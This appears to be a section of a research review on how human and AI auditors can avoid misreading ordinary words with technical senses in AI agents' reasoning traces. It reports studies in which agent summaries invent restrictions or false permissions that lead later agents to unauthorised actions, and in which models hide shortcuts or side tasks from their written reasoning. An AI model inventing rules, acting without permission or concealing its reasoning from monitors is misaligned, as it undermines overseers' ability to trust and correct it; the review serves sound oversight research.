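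Kaplan and Rogness describe short classroom activities that contrast a word's everyday and technical meanings. For "random", the instructor shows a photograph of people in rainbow-striped zebra costumes on a street corner to illustrate the everyday sense of "unexpected", and a picture of a hat, as used for drawing lots, to represent the statistical sense. For the rest of the course, the instructor can refer to the two pictures to remind students that the statistical sense is the one intended.

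In a follow-up with six new instructors, 44% of the 562 students who had done this activity used probability in their definition of "random", compared with 25% of the 267 who had not. For "parameter", 57% of the 74 students who had done an activity defined it correctly, compared with 37% of the 30 others. Only 4% of those who had done an activity gave an everyday definition, compared with 16% of the others. They also did better on an exam question that asked them to recognise a description of a parameter (66% compared with 36%).

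The activities take only two to eight minutes. But the researchers didn't assign students at random, and instructors who took part may have paid more attention to vocabulary in general. The comparison group for "parameter" was so small that the difference in correct definitions could be due to chance. Activities for other words had mixed results, and most students who had seen the hat and the zebras still didn't define "random" in terms of probability.

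An audit team could teach "significant" and "biased" in this way, but defining a word on request is easier than noticing when a long trace uses it in its technical sense.

### Glossaries, marked terms and plain wording

Marking a familiar word in the text can show an auditor that it is being used as a technical term. For example, a program could underline "biased" and show "off target on average" beside it. A glossary at the end of a trace won't help an auditor who sees no reason to open it.

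Someone still has to decide which words to mark. A program working from a fixed list would mark "significant" even where the agent meant "large", and auditors might learn to ignore the marks. It would also miss "aggregator" when the agent used it in a new sense. A wrong definition would be worse than none, because an auditor who was unsure of the word might then stop asking what it meant.

There is better evidence for rewriting in plain words, since patients understood several medical messages better that way. But whoever rewrites a sentence has to understand it first. Kaplan and Rogness also warn that everyday substitutes for technical terms can create new misunderstandings. Even "off target" might suggest to some readers that the agent had missed a goal.

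Training specialists to write plainly may not change how they use the words that matter most here, ordinary words with technical meanings. After their course, the first-year doctors in Coleman and Lin's study used slightly less unexplained jargon, but they still almost never explained ordinary words with special medical meanings, such as "negative", "stable" and "stool". They left all 131 of these terms unexplained before the course and 116 of 118 afterwards. Coleman and Lin counted any attempt as an explanation, although they felt that many were unlikely to help, and they didn't measure whether patients understood the messages.

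A better layout can make auditors faster without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of showing people what a web-browsing agent had done. The final design showed the requirements of the task and the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve participants found errors faster with it (by 0.65 standard deviations), but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85).

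### Paraphrases written by a model

A model can rewrite far more text than a specialist can. But if it misreads the original, its rewrite may still be fluent and omit the word that would have revealed the mistake, as with the summaries that METR's agents wrote.

Paraphrasing can also make a model's reasoning look more certain than it was. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026), one model reworded other models' traces, and the original models then continued from the new wording. The rewording removed expressions of doubt, and the models reached fewer correct answers. In one case, the original model wrote that maybe there was a simpler way to think about the problem, and the paraphrase presented the simpler method without the "maybe".

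An agent that runs out of room for text replaces most of its history with a summary of its own work and continues from there. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, reports that two AI readers found invented restrictions in 1.2% of such summaries from one small model and 2.4% from another, and false permissions in 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively. The true rates may be higher, because the AI readers saw only summaries that a program had flagged.

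In one case, the summary treated an approval as valid after the approver had withdrawn it. When Chu replaced such statements with neutral filler, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. This analysis wasn't planned in advance, and the fall was smaller in a later set of 48 runs, from 17 to 11. The errors were rare, but some led the next agent to act without permission.

A summary can score well on quality and still be inaccurate. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) compared methods of summarising ordinary texts. The closer a method's summaries were to the reference summaries, the less faithful they tended to be to the source, with a correlation of −0.69.

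Auditors should see a paraphrase of a model's reasoning beside the original wording when the original is available. The model's answer to the user is a poor substitute for that wording. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that a monitor reading only the answer would miss 55.4% of the cases in which the model acknowledged in its reasoning that a misleading hint had influenced it.

Rewording may make little difference to model monitors. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), two models tried to find the step that contained an error in each of 285 records. After another model reworded the reasoning at that step, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 61.1% to 62.5% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 58.6% to 58.9%, changes that could easily be due to chance. But the rewording was general and didn't target words with two meanings.

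### Several readers, and what to do when they differ

Having a specialist from the right field read the passage is the most direct way to avoid misreading that field's vocabulary. For other words, two people can independently restate each important passage. If their versions would lead to different verdicts, the passage goes to someone who can check the code, the task instructions or other uses of the word.

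This catches a misreading only if the readers don't share it. Suppose each reader is wrong about a share *p* of passages, and *r* is the correlation between their errors. Both are then wrong about a share

*p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*)

of the passages. The table assumes that *p* is 30% and that readers who are both wrong give the same wrong meaning.

| Correlation between the readers' errors (*r*) | Readers differ, so the passage gets a further check | Both are wrong and nobody notices |
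|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 19.5% |
| 1 | 0% | 30% |

Independent readers create the most extra work because they disagree on 42% of the passages. Readers who learned the same everyday sense of a word rarely disagree, and the team could mistake their agreement for accuracy. In the test of which earlier sentence had influenced a trace, the majority's answer was often wrong.

In Chu's study, two separate runs of the same Claude model served as AI readers and agreed closely, with a kappa between 0.82 and 1.00. Chu then read 60 of the items without AI help and found 18 unsupported statements, only 6 of which both AI readers had confirmed. A second person who read 30 of the items agreed with Chu more closely (0.81) than with the AI readers (0.62). The human readers could also have been wrong, but the close agreement between the AI readers clearly wasn't enough to show that they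 were right.

A team should therefore choose readers who are likely to make different mistakes, such as a statistician and a clinic manager, or models from different companies. Li and colleagues suggest that domain experts or software tools might succeed where their jury of language models failed. For instance, a tool that analyses the agent's code instead of its trace can't misread the word "nuisance" in the trace.

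Adding more readers can't recover information that the model never wrote down. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* introduces nine tasks in which reasoning traces omit or misrepresent what drove a model's behaviour. On these tasks, human reviewers and leading models with optimised instructions often did no better than chance.

### Changing how the model writes

Auditors would have less to work out if the model defined its own labels. Clearer instructions can improve at least the notes agents write. Chu replaced a vague sentence in the agents' instructions, "Some actions need approval," with one that explained where such requirements come from. The share of summaries with invented restrictions fell from 5.0% to 1.8%, and from 1.8% to 0.3% on a separate set of tasks. The agents still asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before. A developer could similarly ask agents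 to define each new label in their notes, although Chu didn't test this.

Models might not follow the same request in their reasoning traces. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports testing 13 models on instructions such as writing their reasoning in lowercase or avoiding certain words. Depending on the model, they complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Defining a term may be easier than avoiding one. OpenAI finds the low scores reassuring, because models that can't control their reasoning may also be unable to hide things in it.

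Developers could instead train models to keep to standard language. Auditors could then rely on dictionaries and textbooks, and what they learned from one model's traces would be more likely to apply to the next. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) discusses a related requirement, that a model's reasoning should still work if another model rewords the trace every few steps and the original model has to continue from the new version.

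This rewording would also act as a substitution test, because if a model performed just as well with it, the model probably wouldn't depend on special meanings. Without training, rewording can moderately reduce performance, but Anthropic's system card for Mythos suggests that training makes current models robust to some forms of rewording. Rewording wouldn't help with "biased" if it kept the word.

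The main objection is that training pressure on written reasoning can change what a model discloses as well as how clearly it writes. Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon describes a training run in which a penalty accidentally applied to the written reasoning made a model less open about its shortcuts. Similarly, if a grader penalised "scoreboard" as non-standard, the model might stop mentioning its grading instead of finding a plainer word for it.

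Even training that isn't meant to hide anything may make a model disclose less. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) compares an ordinary model with a version whose reasoning was easier to control. The controllable version was harder to monitor on several tests, although it wasn't told to hide its reasoning. It appeared to complete side tasks without mentioning them in its trace.

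The effect seems to depend on the kind of pressure. According to *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), training models to reason more briefly usually made their traces less faithful, but the models still acknowledged biasing influences about as often as before. Some methods shortened the reasoning by 40% to 65% without reducing faithfulness.

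None of these experiments trained a model to use words in their standard senses, so the downsides of doing so are unknown. OpenAI has committed not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models. A developer who tried such training would need to check whether auditors understood the model's words better and whether the model still disclosed things like hints and shortcuts.

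### The remedies compared

The ratings in the last column are for how well each remedy would work against misread words in traces, so they are lower than they would be for the tasks researchers tested.

| Remedy | Error it targets | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed summaries | Not knowing which passages one has understood | Moderate. Many experiments with students, but no clear gain in comprehension |
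| Expecting questions about what follows from a passage | Not knowing which passages one has understood | Limited. A large effect in three experiments |
| Written explanation before a verdict | Overconfidence | Mixed. Confidence often falls but can stay too high |
| Teaching both senses | Not knowing that a technical sense exists | Limited. Better definitions in classes, without random assignment |
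| Glossaries and marked terms | Not suspecting a second sense | Weak. No direct test on traces |
| Plain rewriting by someone who knows the term | Taking the everyday sense | Moderate for medical phrases, untested for traces |
| Training specialists to avoid jargon | Passing ambiguous words on to other readers | Weak. Almost no change in explanations of familiar words |
| Model-written paraphrases | Difficulty in following the text | Weak. They can add errors and remove doubts |
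| Independent readings, with a further check when they differ | Misreadings that readers don't share | Limited. Agreement can reflect a shared mistake |
| Asking agents to define labels in their notes | Labels coined during a task | Indirect. Clearer instructions reduced a related error |
| Training for standard language | Semantic drift | Untested for this purpose, with a risk of less disclosure |
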